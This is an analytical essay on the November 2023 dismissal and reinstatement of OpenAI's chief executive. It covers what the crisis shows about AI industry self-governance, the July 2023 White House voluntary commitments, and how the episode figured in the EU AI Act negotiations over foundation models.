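# AI company leadership crises as evidence about industry self-governance

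## What self-governance meant at OpenAI and in the AI industry in 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Legislators, former directors and commentators have since cited this leadership crisis and later ones to argue that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need external oversight, meaning scrutiny by a body that the company does not control and that can compel disclosure or action. Others answer that one company's failure is weak evidence about an industry, or that a failed board is different from a broken safety promise.

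A leadership crisis here means a public conflict over who runs a company or whom it answers to. Self-governance means one company restraining itself through its own board, charter, policies and staff. Industry self-regulation is the broader practice of companies setting and enforcing shared rules, with a public regulator absent or only in the background. In 2023 OpenAI had one of the most ambitious self-governance schemes among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

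### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, its founders had considered other forms, but they saw no feasible way to start a government project and did not want a single profit-seeking company to hold artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology they hoped to build. OpenAI describes AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders set out to raise $1 billion, but within four years they had concluded that they would need several times as much, mostly for computing power.

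Their solution was a subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance on a maximum return, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the charity. A hundredfold return is rare for a startup, so the cap would limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which was the case the founders had in mind.

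The charity's board governed the subsidiary, an arrangement known as nonprofit control, and the subsidiary's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman summed up the arrangement in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the U.S. Senate* in May 2023: "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

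Humanity could not sue to enforce the directors' duties, however. A charity has no shareholders, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court over a breach, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. Day to day, the mission therefore depended on the board, which had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent. Altman had told the Senate in May that independent directors were in the majority, but by November they made up only half the board. Removing him took a majority, so they needed at least one executive's vote, and Sutskever joined them.

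The largest investor was Microsoft. It put in $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, about $13 billion in all, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed a British merger inquiry. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, give the stake as a reported 49 percent, with 75 percent of OpenAI's profits going to Microsoft until it had earned back its money. That stake carried little formal power. Microsoft could vote only on the usual protections for financial investors, and by 2023 it had no right to name a director. (Earlier agreements had given it that right, and it never used it.)

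Microsoft did have practical leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI had to run its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included AGI. The Competition and Markets Authority considered that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, meaning it could sway the company's policy without being able to decide it. Microsoft acknowledged this during the inquiry, though OpenAI had at first denied it.

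This structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity kept control and the investors received ordinary shares without a cap.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, without warning Microsoft, and took Brockman off the board. OpenAI (2023) said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but over the weekend the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Sunday evening Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter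 to resign and follow him unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. The staff wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had promised every employee a position, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*. By the end of that day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined the board. The new board took office on 29 November, and OpenAI said that it would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft.

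### Four layers of restraint

Much of the commentary since then has used "self-regulation" for at least four different arrangements, which involve different people and can fail independently.

Self-governance at OpenAI relied on the board's power over executives, an arrangement that broke down in November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive. On paper, they could have gone further. Platformer notes that the company's charter gave Toner, one of the directors, the power to halt work on AGI. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had a comparable structure. It was a public benefit corporation from early on, and a trust with no financial beneficiaries would eventually elect three of its five directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that both companies have the same built-in conflict, because each takes money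 from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed people decide how much of that profit to give up. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the board, and its goal is to make money for them. Whether nonprofit control is a sound idea is a separate debate.

A company's own safety policies, by contrast, state what the company will do no matter who runs it. OpenAI's Charter is an early example. In it, the company said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer. Safety frameworks are more detailed policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company writes these policies itself and can change them. OpenAI said in 2019 that it might update even its corporate structure "as the world changes", though it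 described its commitment to the mission as fixed.

Voluntary commitments to governments are public safety promises that no law obliges a company to keep. The best-known set from 2023 is the one that leading developers gave the White House in July, which included a promise to publish a report on every significant new model. Breaking that promise would embarrass a company, and outsiders could check whether a report had been published more easily than they could observe most boardroom decisions.

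Shared rules for the whole AI industry barely existed in 2023. The closest example is in the same July White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which the companies promised to establish or join a forum that would develop and adopt common safety standards. The document gave the forum no power to inspect or punish its members, so the forum fell short of a full self-regulatory organization, which writes rules for its members and enforces them under a government agency's supervision.

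All four differ from external oversight, of which the crisis produced a small example. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, because Microsoft's part in Altman's return suggested that it might have gained control of OpenAI. The authority sent both companies formal demands for information and read their internal documents. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership. The inquiry was about competition, and the authority had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's models were safe.

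### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies made the July commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the privacy group EPIC lists them in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more joined in September, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The July text contains eight promises:

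1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a system do harm. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments, partly through the forum on common standards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and against insiders.
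4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it falls short and how it fared in safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

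These commitments vary a good deal in how much they require. An outsider can find out whether a company runs a bounty scheme for flaws or has published a report. Judging whether a company has broken a promise to prioritise research is much harder, because the text sets no budget or deadline. Anyone who later checked whether the companies had kept their word had to deal with that vagueness.

The promises were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The promises about testing and reporting therefore did not apply to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The White House document named no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. The companies intended the promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the document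 described the promises as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

Those obligations were still some way off in 2023, when US federal law imposed almost no binding duty specifically on frontier developers. General law did apply to them. Fortune (2023) reported in May that federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke civil rights or consumer protection law, but that there was no immediate sign Congress would write sweeping new rules for AI. In July, the law firm DWT expected binding requirements to take time, whether they came by executive order, regulation or statute (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). An executive order followed in October. Lostri and colleagues, writing a week after Altman's return, judged that the order mostly started studies and work on guidance, and put some requirements on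 federal contractors. Several of its toughest provisions applied only to models that nobody had yet built. So when OpenAI's board lost its fight, no federal regulator had a duty to examine the company's most advanced models.

### Three claims

People who cite the crisis tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that OpenAI's board failed, that AI companies cannot govern themselves, and that government should therefore regulate them.

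The claim that the board failed is about a few people over a few days, and it can mean more than one thing. The directors used a power they lawfully held but could not make their decision last. That failure of control leaves open whether they were wrong to act. Platformer argued that they had botched the job but were still right to worry about the terms on which companies build AI.

The claim that AI companies cannot govern themselves is much broader. It covers companies with quite different boards, as well as safety policies, public promises and shared standards, none of which the dismissal directly tested. Drawing that conclusion from the events at OpenAI requires arguing that the pressures that defeated this board would also defeat restraint elsewhere. The obvious candidates are investors' money, employees who own equity and dependence on a single supplier of computing power. This argument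 may well be right, but five days at one company are not enough to establish it.

Whether government should regulate AI depends on how serious the dangers are, whether a regulator would handle them better than the companies do, and what drawbacks the rules would have. Lostri and colleagues conclude that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves is unrealistic, but they decline to say whether regulation is the right strategy overall. They argue that if society wants AI regulated, the rules will have to come from government. The case for regulation can also be made without judging OpenAI's board. The White House had called for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" in July 2023, four months before the directors dismissed Altman.

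## November 2023: the first arguments that self-regulation had failed

On 21 November, while Altman's return was still uncertain, *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI's undoing* (Chapman and Pigman, 2023) quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said that nobody could trust companies to regulate AI when "even their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted". Marcus wanted government regulation, particularly from the European Union. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, instead blamed the upheaval on people who had "hysterically amplified" minuscule risks.

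Over the following weeks, critics of self-regulation developed two main arguments. The incentive argument is that commercial pressure will defeat a company's attempts to restrain itself. The accountability argument is that a handful of private individuals should not be making these decisions, however well they make them. Many articles mixed the two, but the incentive argument depends much more on why the board dismissed Altman.

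### What people knew about the board's motive

OpenAI's board accused Sam Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, published just after his return, described the reason for his firing as a mystery and cited an internal memo that ruled out "malfeasance".

Accounts of why the board had removed Altman conflicted. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relayed a Bloomberg story, based on one unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development. It also relayed a report that Sutskever had told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. Shear (2023), the new interim chief executive, wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman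 over "any specific disagreement on safety", which left open the possibility of a more general one. The journalist Karen Hao had just co-written an article for The Atlantic based on interviews with ten current and former employees. When Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, asked her whether the reason was still unknown, she replied that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea."

Later evidence favours Shear's account, with some complications. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Fortune (2025) noted later reports that several executives, including Murati and Sutskever, had questioned whether Altman was suitable for the job. Trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors who cannot rely on what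 the chief executive tells them will struggle to supervise safety. Still, those who wrote in November 2023 that the board had acted to slow AI down were guessing.

### The incentive argument

Lostri and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument on 28 November in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They begin by observing that a company that values both safety and sales will sometimes have to choose between them. OpenAI had tried to settle that choice in advance through nonprofit control. Altman had himself promoted this arrangement, telling Bloomberg in June that it was important that the board could fire him.

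When the board fired Altman, employees and Microsoft made the decision impossible to sustain. Lostri and colleagues add that the attempt could easily have made things worse from the board's point of view, because Altman was about to leave a company with some internal checks for one that would encourage him to build and release models as fast as possible. More generally, a board's power to dismiss a chief executive does little to slow the work if a rival will hire that person and most of the staff within days.

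Lostri and colleagues then move from OpenAI to the wider market. Skilled researchers can choose their employer, and few will prefer a company whose board has said that destroying the company might be consistent with its mission. Investors may draw a similar conclusion. A cautious company could therefore lose staff and funding to less cautious ones. Lostri and colleagues conclude that AI companies have no credible way to commit to going slowly.

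A company's promise of caution is credible only if something will hold the company to it when caution hurts its business, even though its leaders may mean what they say. OpenAI's board was supposed to do that. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, said in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He thought it was probably useful to have found out.

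Lostri and colleagues use cybersecurity to show that the problem extends beyond one company. For decades, American software companies faced little liability for selling insecure products. Even after the danger to individuals and infrastructure was obvious, the government promoted voluntary frameworks rather than firm requirements. Secure design slows development, and companies gained little by accepting the delay. The Biden administration eventually acknowledged the failure in its National Cyber Strategy, which called for software makers to bear more responsibility.

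This comparison may be better evidence than the boardroom story, since it concerns a whole industry over many years and does not depend on anyone's motives in November 2023. But the article treats the failure of voluntary cybersecurity as common knowledge and does not measure it. A strategy calling for more accountability also cannot show that binding rules would have worked better. Lostri and colleagues leave that question open for AI as well and consider it plausible that regulation would obstruct the technology's benefits.

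Wade and Bach (2023), professors at the Swiss business school IMD, made a similar comparison with the early internet. Technology entrepreneurs had persuaded the Clinton administration that online business could regulate itself, using seller ratings and opt-outs instead of liability law and privacy rules. Governments stepped in later, once the stakes were high enough. Wade and Bach said they often preferred private governance to heavy-handed intervention, especially for new technologies, but doubted that society could safely wait as long with AI.

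Former US Labor Secretary Robert Reich wrote in *What's the real Frankenstein monster of AI?* that "money triumphs in the end," though he worried that money corrupts government too. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a Brussels think tank, thought that only governments could say no to investors.

These arguments may be weaker if the board did not act over safety. Lostri and colleagues called the immediate cause "still unclear", but wrote that the board had judged Altman to be failing its mission of cautious research. They cited circumstantial evidence: a reported letter from OpenAI researchers about an algorithmic breakthrough called Q*, a paper in which Toner praised Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's, and a reported approach to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about taking Altman's job and merging the companies. They acknowledged that, with Sutskever on the board, it is hard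 to see how the directors could have been unaware of OpenAI's own research. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* noted that the Q* story was also in dispute.

If the directors fired Altman only because they had stopped trusting him as a manager, the crisis was not a case of commerce defeating safety. It would still support the narrower claim that a board with the legal power to remove its chief executive could not keep him out, and that a board trying to stop a dangerous product would probably face the same opposition from the same people. The opinion article in Scientific American made roughly this argument, conceding that nobody knew why the board had fired Altman but maintaining that money had overwhelmed the nonprofit's protections.

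Even the narrower claim is disputable, since the directors may have lost because they handled the dismissal badly. Wade and Bach defended the directors' right to act but accused them of "bungling". WilmerHale later found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, which suggests that they had not prepared for a fight. Perhaps a board that warned Microsoft, explained itself to staff and had a successor ready would have won. We cannot tell from the events of that week, because the board faced strong commercial pressure and made serious mistakes at the same time.

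### The accountability argument

Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) appeared on 21 November, before the outcome was known. The London policy institute suggested that an idealistic governance model might have lost to commercial reality, but that the explanation might also be simpler, such as personal rivalries or a threatened sale of shares. Its main complaint, which applied in either case, was that a "tiny cadre" of technology leaders, companies and investors controlled a technology of great importance while public oversight lagged behind.

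Hao made the same point to Hendrix. She was troubled that three board members could change the direction of AI development behind closed doors while almost everyone else could only watch. It did not matter to her whether Altman stayed or went.

If the board had won, Altman would have stayed out, most of the staff would have remained, and OpenAI might have released its products more slowly. The incentive argument would then have lost its main evidence, and people would probably have cited OpenAI as proof that a company can restrain itself. The accountability argument would have been just as strong, because four directors whom the public had not chosen would have changed the course of the world's best-known AI company and publicly explained it with only one vague phrase about candour.

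In GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, argued that deciding which risks are acceptable requires public research and scrutiny. She called for government to set up independent oversight, the conclusion many advocates of regulation wanted. She suspected that the dispute involved the effects of future models on society, but her argument does not depend on this. The title came from her description of members of Congress asking Altman how to regulate AI.

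Asked later what she would do if she were back in the European Parliament, Schaake said that she would work on regulation "before, during, and after this drama". She already saw the problem, and the crisis was a vivid example of it. She would presumably have recommended regulation even if Altman had never lost his job.

Hao's conclusion for policymakers was more cautious. She thought officials already relied too heavily on AI companies, especially OpenAI, when deciding how to regulate them. Someone in Washington had told her that officials always spoke to the companies and then had to work out who else to consult. Rules written that way could entrench the power of the people she was worried about. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, did take a step toward outside scrutiny that week. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*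 reported that the agency voted on 21 November to let its staff compel documents and testimony in investigations of companies selling AI services.

In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas shared the objection to unaccountable power but wanted a different remedy. They took no position on whether the board was right to fire Altman, but argued that it lacked legitimacy, which they defined as the authority to issue binding orders. In their view, accountability requires at a minimum that people who make decisions give reasons for them. OpenAI's directors had given almost none to employees or the public.

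They described state regulation as a "sluggish bureaucracy" and placed more hope in democratic governance of the companies themselves, through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary members of the public deliberate on policy. Their article was therefore not a straightforward call for government regulation, but their proposal might still amount to external oversight if a company could neither choose the assembly nor ignore its decisions.

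Landemore and Tasioulas also thought the lack of legitimacy helped explain why the board's opponents overcame it so easily. This argument is less convincing than their objection to the board's silence. Good reasons might have won over some employees, but an assembly's endorsement would not have stopped Microsoft from offering the rest of them jobs.

### The early sceptics

Many people saw the same events as evidence of a badly run board. David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College Business School, called the episode a "colossal failure of governance" and said it happened partly because the company had grown faster than its directors could oversee it. Evan Epstein, who teaches corporate law in San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that Silicon Valley tended to neglect governance and that bad governance could destroy a company. Neither diagnosis depends on why the board acted, and neither leads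 directly to regulation, because the obvious remedy is to improve the board.

Phil Siegel, who founded a nonprofit that simulates responses to threats, told Fox News he hoped investors would demand a larger and more accountable board with several experienced directors. He was "not sure you can regulate that", and he thought OpenAI would have passed most regulatory hurdles anyway. Siegel has a point about competence, since a licence or a safety test would not have made the directors better at dismissing a chief executive. But his remedy does little to address concerns about commercial pressure, because a board built to satisfy investors is unlikely to stand up to them.

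Some doubted that the crisis revealed much about AI. Samuel Mangold-Lenett, an editor at The Federalist, told Fox News that businesses regularly go through leadership struggles, and that regulation could slow American companies while China pressed ahead. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, described an unusual company in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance*. It noted that OpenAI was neither publicly traded nor entirely for-profit, and that its board was small. OpenAI's unusual structure also makes it harder to generalise from the crisis to other AI companies.

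In *Don't Trust a Model U.N. Nerd*, Wolfe (2023) thought the dismissal increasingly looked like the result of "petty drama" and personal tensions. If so, the incentive argument is much weaker, but the accountability argument is arguably stronger, because a private quarrel is an even worse reason than a policy dispute to upend a company whose products so many people use.

Stuttaford (2023), in *AI*, a column for National Review Online, inferred from the board's closing statement about OpenAI's mission that it had acted over safety, and he considered this a good reason to abandon OpenAI's governance arrangement altogether. He argued that AI companies should have ordinary boards that aim to make money for shareholders, and that elected governments should decide how to protect humanity's interests. He also noted that nearly all the staff had been ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, which seemed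 odd for people who feared that AI might end the world. He expected regulatory supervision to increase and wanted rules that worked as "guardrails rather than roadblocks". His view of who should make decisions for society was closer to that of Lostri and colleagues than his tone suggests.

Mangu-Ward (2024) challenged the case for regulation in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. She accepted that OpenAI's structure had probably been the wrong approach, but saw no reason to expect better from politicians when the best-informed people in the field disagreed so deeply. Large companies with a head start might also shape new rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture). This objection applies to both arguments for outside control, whatever the board's motive, because evidence that companies govern themselves badly doesn't show that governments would do it well.

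Mangu-Ward also pointed out that OpenAI had competitors offering different combinations of safety, profitability and speed. In her view, customers and staff who dislike one company's approach can go elsewhere. Lostri and colleagues instead saw competition as a pressure to rush, citing reports that OpenAI had released ChatGPT quickly partly because it feared that its safety-minded rival Anthropic was developing its own chatbot.

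## Late 2023: the crisis and the EU negotiations over foundation models

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, European negotiators expected to hold their last meeting on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, less than three weeks later. They still disagreed about whether developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, should face binding rules or follow a code of conduct. The Act is therefore a good test of whether the crisis changed policy as well as commentary.

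### Three institutions and a tiered plan

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, each decide what changes they want, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain negotiated for the governments in late 2023 because it held the Council's rotating presidency.

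The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and placing stricter rules on others. It had no provisions on general-purpose models, according to a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Council added some duties while France held the presidency. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed obligations for every foundation model, regardless of its use.

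By the trilogue of 24 October the Parliament had moved toward a tiered approach, and on 5 November Spain circulated a draft. Under it, all developers of foundation models would have to document their models' capabilities and limitations and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define this top tier within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites an estimate by The Future Society that about ten developers would qualify, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

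The plan collapsed within a week. At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing. IAPP (2023), the association of privacy professionals, places the clash with the Parliament at a technical meeting on 10 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament's representatives walked out together because Spain had no clear mandate to negotiate.

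Spain could not count on outvoting the three governments. The Council normally needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them, so they needed only one more country to block a text. On 21 November, Table.Media expected binding rules for foundation models not to get a majority.

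### What "mandatory self-regulation" meant

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the law should regulate those and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they circulated the paper on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported the agreement on 20 November.

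The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits, which every developer of a foundation model would write and make available. The governments suggested including details that companies already tended to publish, such as the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer to this body for breaking the code, and the body would publish suspected violations.

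The EU would impose no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the violations, the EU could create a sanctions system, but only after analysing the violations and assessing the likely effects of penalties. The governments also opposed separate tiers of obligations, so OpenAI would have had to meet no more requirements for GPT-4 than a start-up would for its first model.

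Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. The question is fair, but Bareis overstated the case by claiming that the proposal involved no external check. The plan fell between a voluntary commitment and external oversight. Developers would have had to publish a model card, but at first they would have risked little more than embarrassment if the card was poor.

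Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, rejected the paper. He pointed out that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for (Meyer, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023). An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

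Critics attributed the three governments' position largely to two start-ups building foundation models, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models, and the German government adopted the same position. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, the founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

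Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two companies' lobbying "tipped the scales". The meetings and the matching arguments make this plausible, but they do not show what the governments would have done without the lobbying. French leaders had their own reasons for wanting European models. Tech Monitor reported that economy minister Bruno Le Maire warned at a technology conference in mid-2023 that if Europe regulated before investing, it would end up regulating American technology. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, traces France's position to its centralised state and its long-standing wish for strategic autonomy.

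The larger American companies were also lobbying. In October, Microsoft urged governments to regulate only the most capable foundation models, while Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier.

### How the crisis entered the talks

France's first public response to the dismissal came from its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. On 18 November he wrote that Altman and his team were welcome in France, according to Reuters' *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman welcome in France, minister says* (2023). The French government was then asking the EU to rely on a code of conduct for developers, and it apparently saw the turmoil at the best-known developer as a chance to recruit.

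Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, drew the opposite lesson. He said Altman's dismissal and apparent move to Microsoft showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", and that rules for the most powerful models had to be enforceable. Reuters published his statement on 21 November in *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023).

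Benifei was worried about how long a promise lasts, a slightly different concern from the arguments American commentators were making about incentives and accountability. A government may reach an understanding with a chief executive it trusts, but a board can replace that person overnight, and the successor may have other priorities. Europe had tried this kind of diplomacy earlier in 2023, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met the EU commissioner Thierry Breton to announce a voluntary AI Pact that would operate until the Act took effect.

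The crisis exposed this weakness but did not show that any promise had failed because of it. OpenAI's July commitments to the White House did not lapse when Altman lost his job, but nobody could have enforced them against his successor, and Benifei's objection holds to that extent. It applies less well to the three governments' plan, which would have required model cards from a company no matter who ran it. But because the plan had no penalties at the start, how carefully a company followed the code would still have depended a great deal on its leaders.

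Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, also told Reuters that the episode showed the need for regulation. She cited a lack of transparency and dependence on a few influential companies, reasons closer to the accountability argument. She belonged to a member state's government, so support for strict rules extended beyond the Parliament.

Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, was more careful. In France 24's *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*, an interview from the days after the dismissal, he declined to guess why the board had acted. He thought the lesson for Europeans was that these models needed oversight because of their impact, their versatility and the number of products that would soon contain them. All three reasons would have applied even without the crisis at OpenAI.

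In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*, former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid (2023) opened with Altman's removal and return, but relied on the example of social media companies that had known for years about harm to girls and young women and failed to act. At a press briefing on 7 December, an expert who opposed self-regulation used Elon Musk's Twitter as an example of how a company that loses interest in a voluntary code can leave it (transcript in Science Media Center, 2023). Twitter was the more relevant precedent for a debate about codes of conduct, since OpenAI's crisis did not involve a company abandoning a shared code.

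None of the three governments seems to have answered Benifei publicly. Their paper does not mention OpenAI, and they had agreed on its main ideas before the dismissal. The closest thing to a reply came on 13 December, after the negotiations were over, when German digital minister Volker Wissing told a parliamentary committee that a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of wealthy democracies was still the right approach. He added that France and Italy held much the same position as Germany. His remarks are in the committee's minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023).

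### The December agreement and the code of practice

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. According to Taylor Wessing, it kept two tiers but weakened the rules overall. All developers would document their models with model cards, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would accept further monitoring. The Commission proposed using computing power as the initial measure of that risk. It would also draw up non-binding codes of practice, and its text did not mention sanctions.

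The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused. By early on 7 December they had provisionally agreed on general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models), leaving police use of AI as the main obstacle. They reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 (*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, 2024), and the Council followed in May.

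Under the Act, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a systemic risk.

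The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations) to train it. The Commission can add models below this threshold to the category, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not belong there. Developers of models in this category must also test them, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 met the threshold.

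The code of practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Fortune (2023) reported in December that developers of systemic-risk models would "need to sign onto a voluntary code", but the adopted law makes only the duties mandatory. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies, and one that refuses must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

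Independent experts completed the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, so refusing to sign has different consequences from leaving a purely voluntary code.

The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their developers until 2 August 2026. On that timetable, the Commission has had this power for only four months as of early December 2026, too short a time to judge how well the system works. Talks on postponing some of the Act's other rules until December 2027 broke down in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* (2026). Negotiators later reached an agreement.

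### Whether the crisis changed the Act

The timing is the best evidence that the OpenAI crisis influenced the negotiations. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy rejected separate tiers and immediate sanctions, and less than three weeks later negotiators agreed on binding duties in two tiers. In between, Benifei and van Huffelen publicly used OpenAI's troubles to argue against self-regulation. If this argument persuaded the three governments, or made their position too embarrassing to defend, events would have happened in roughly this order.

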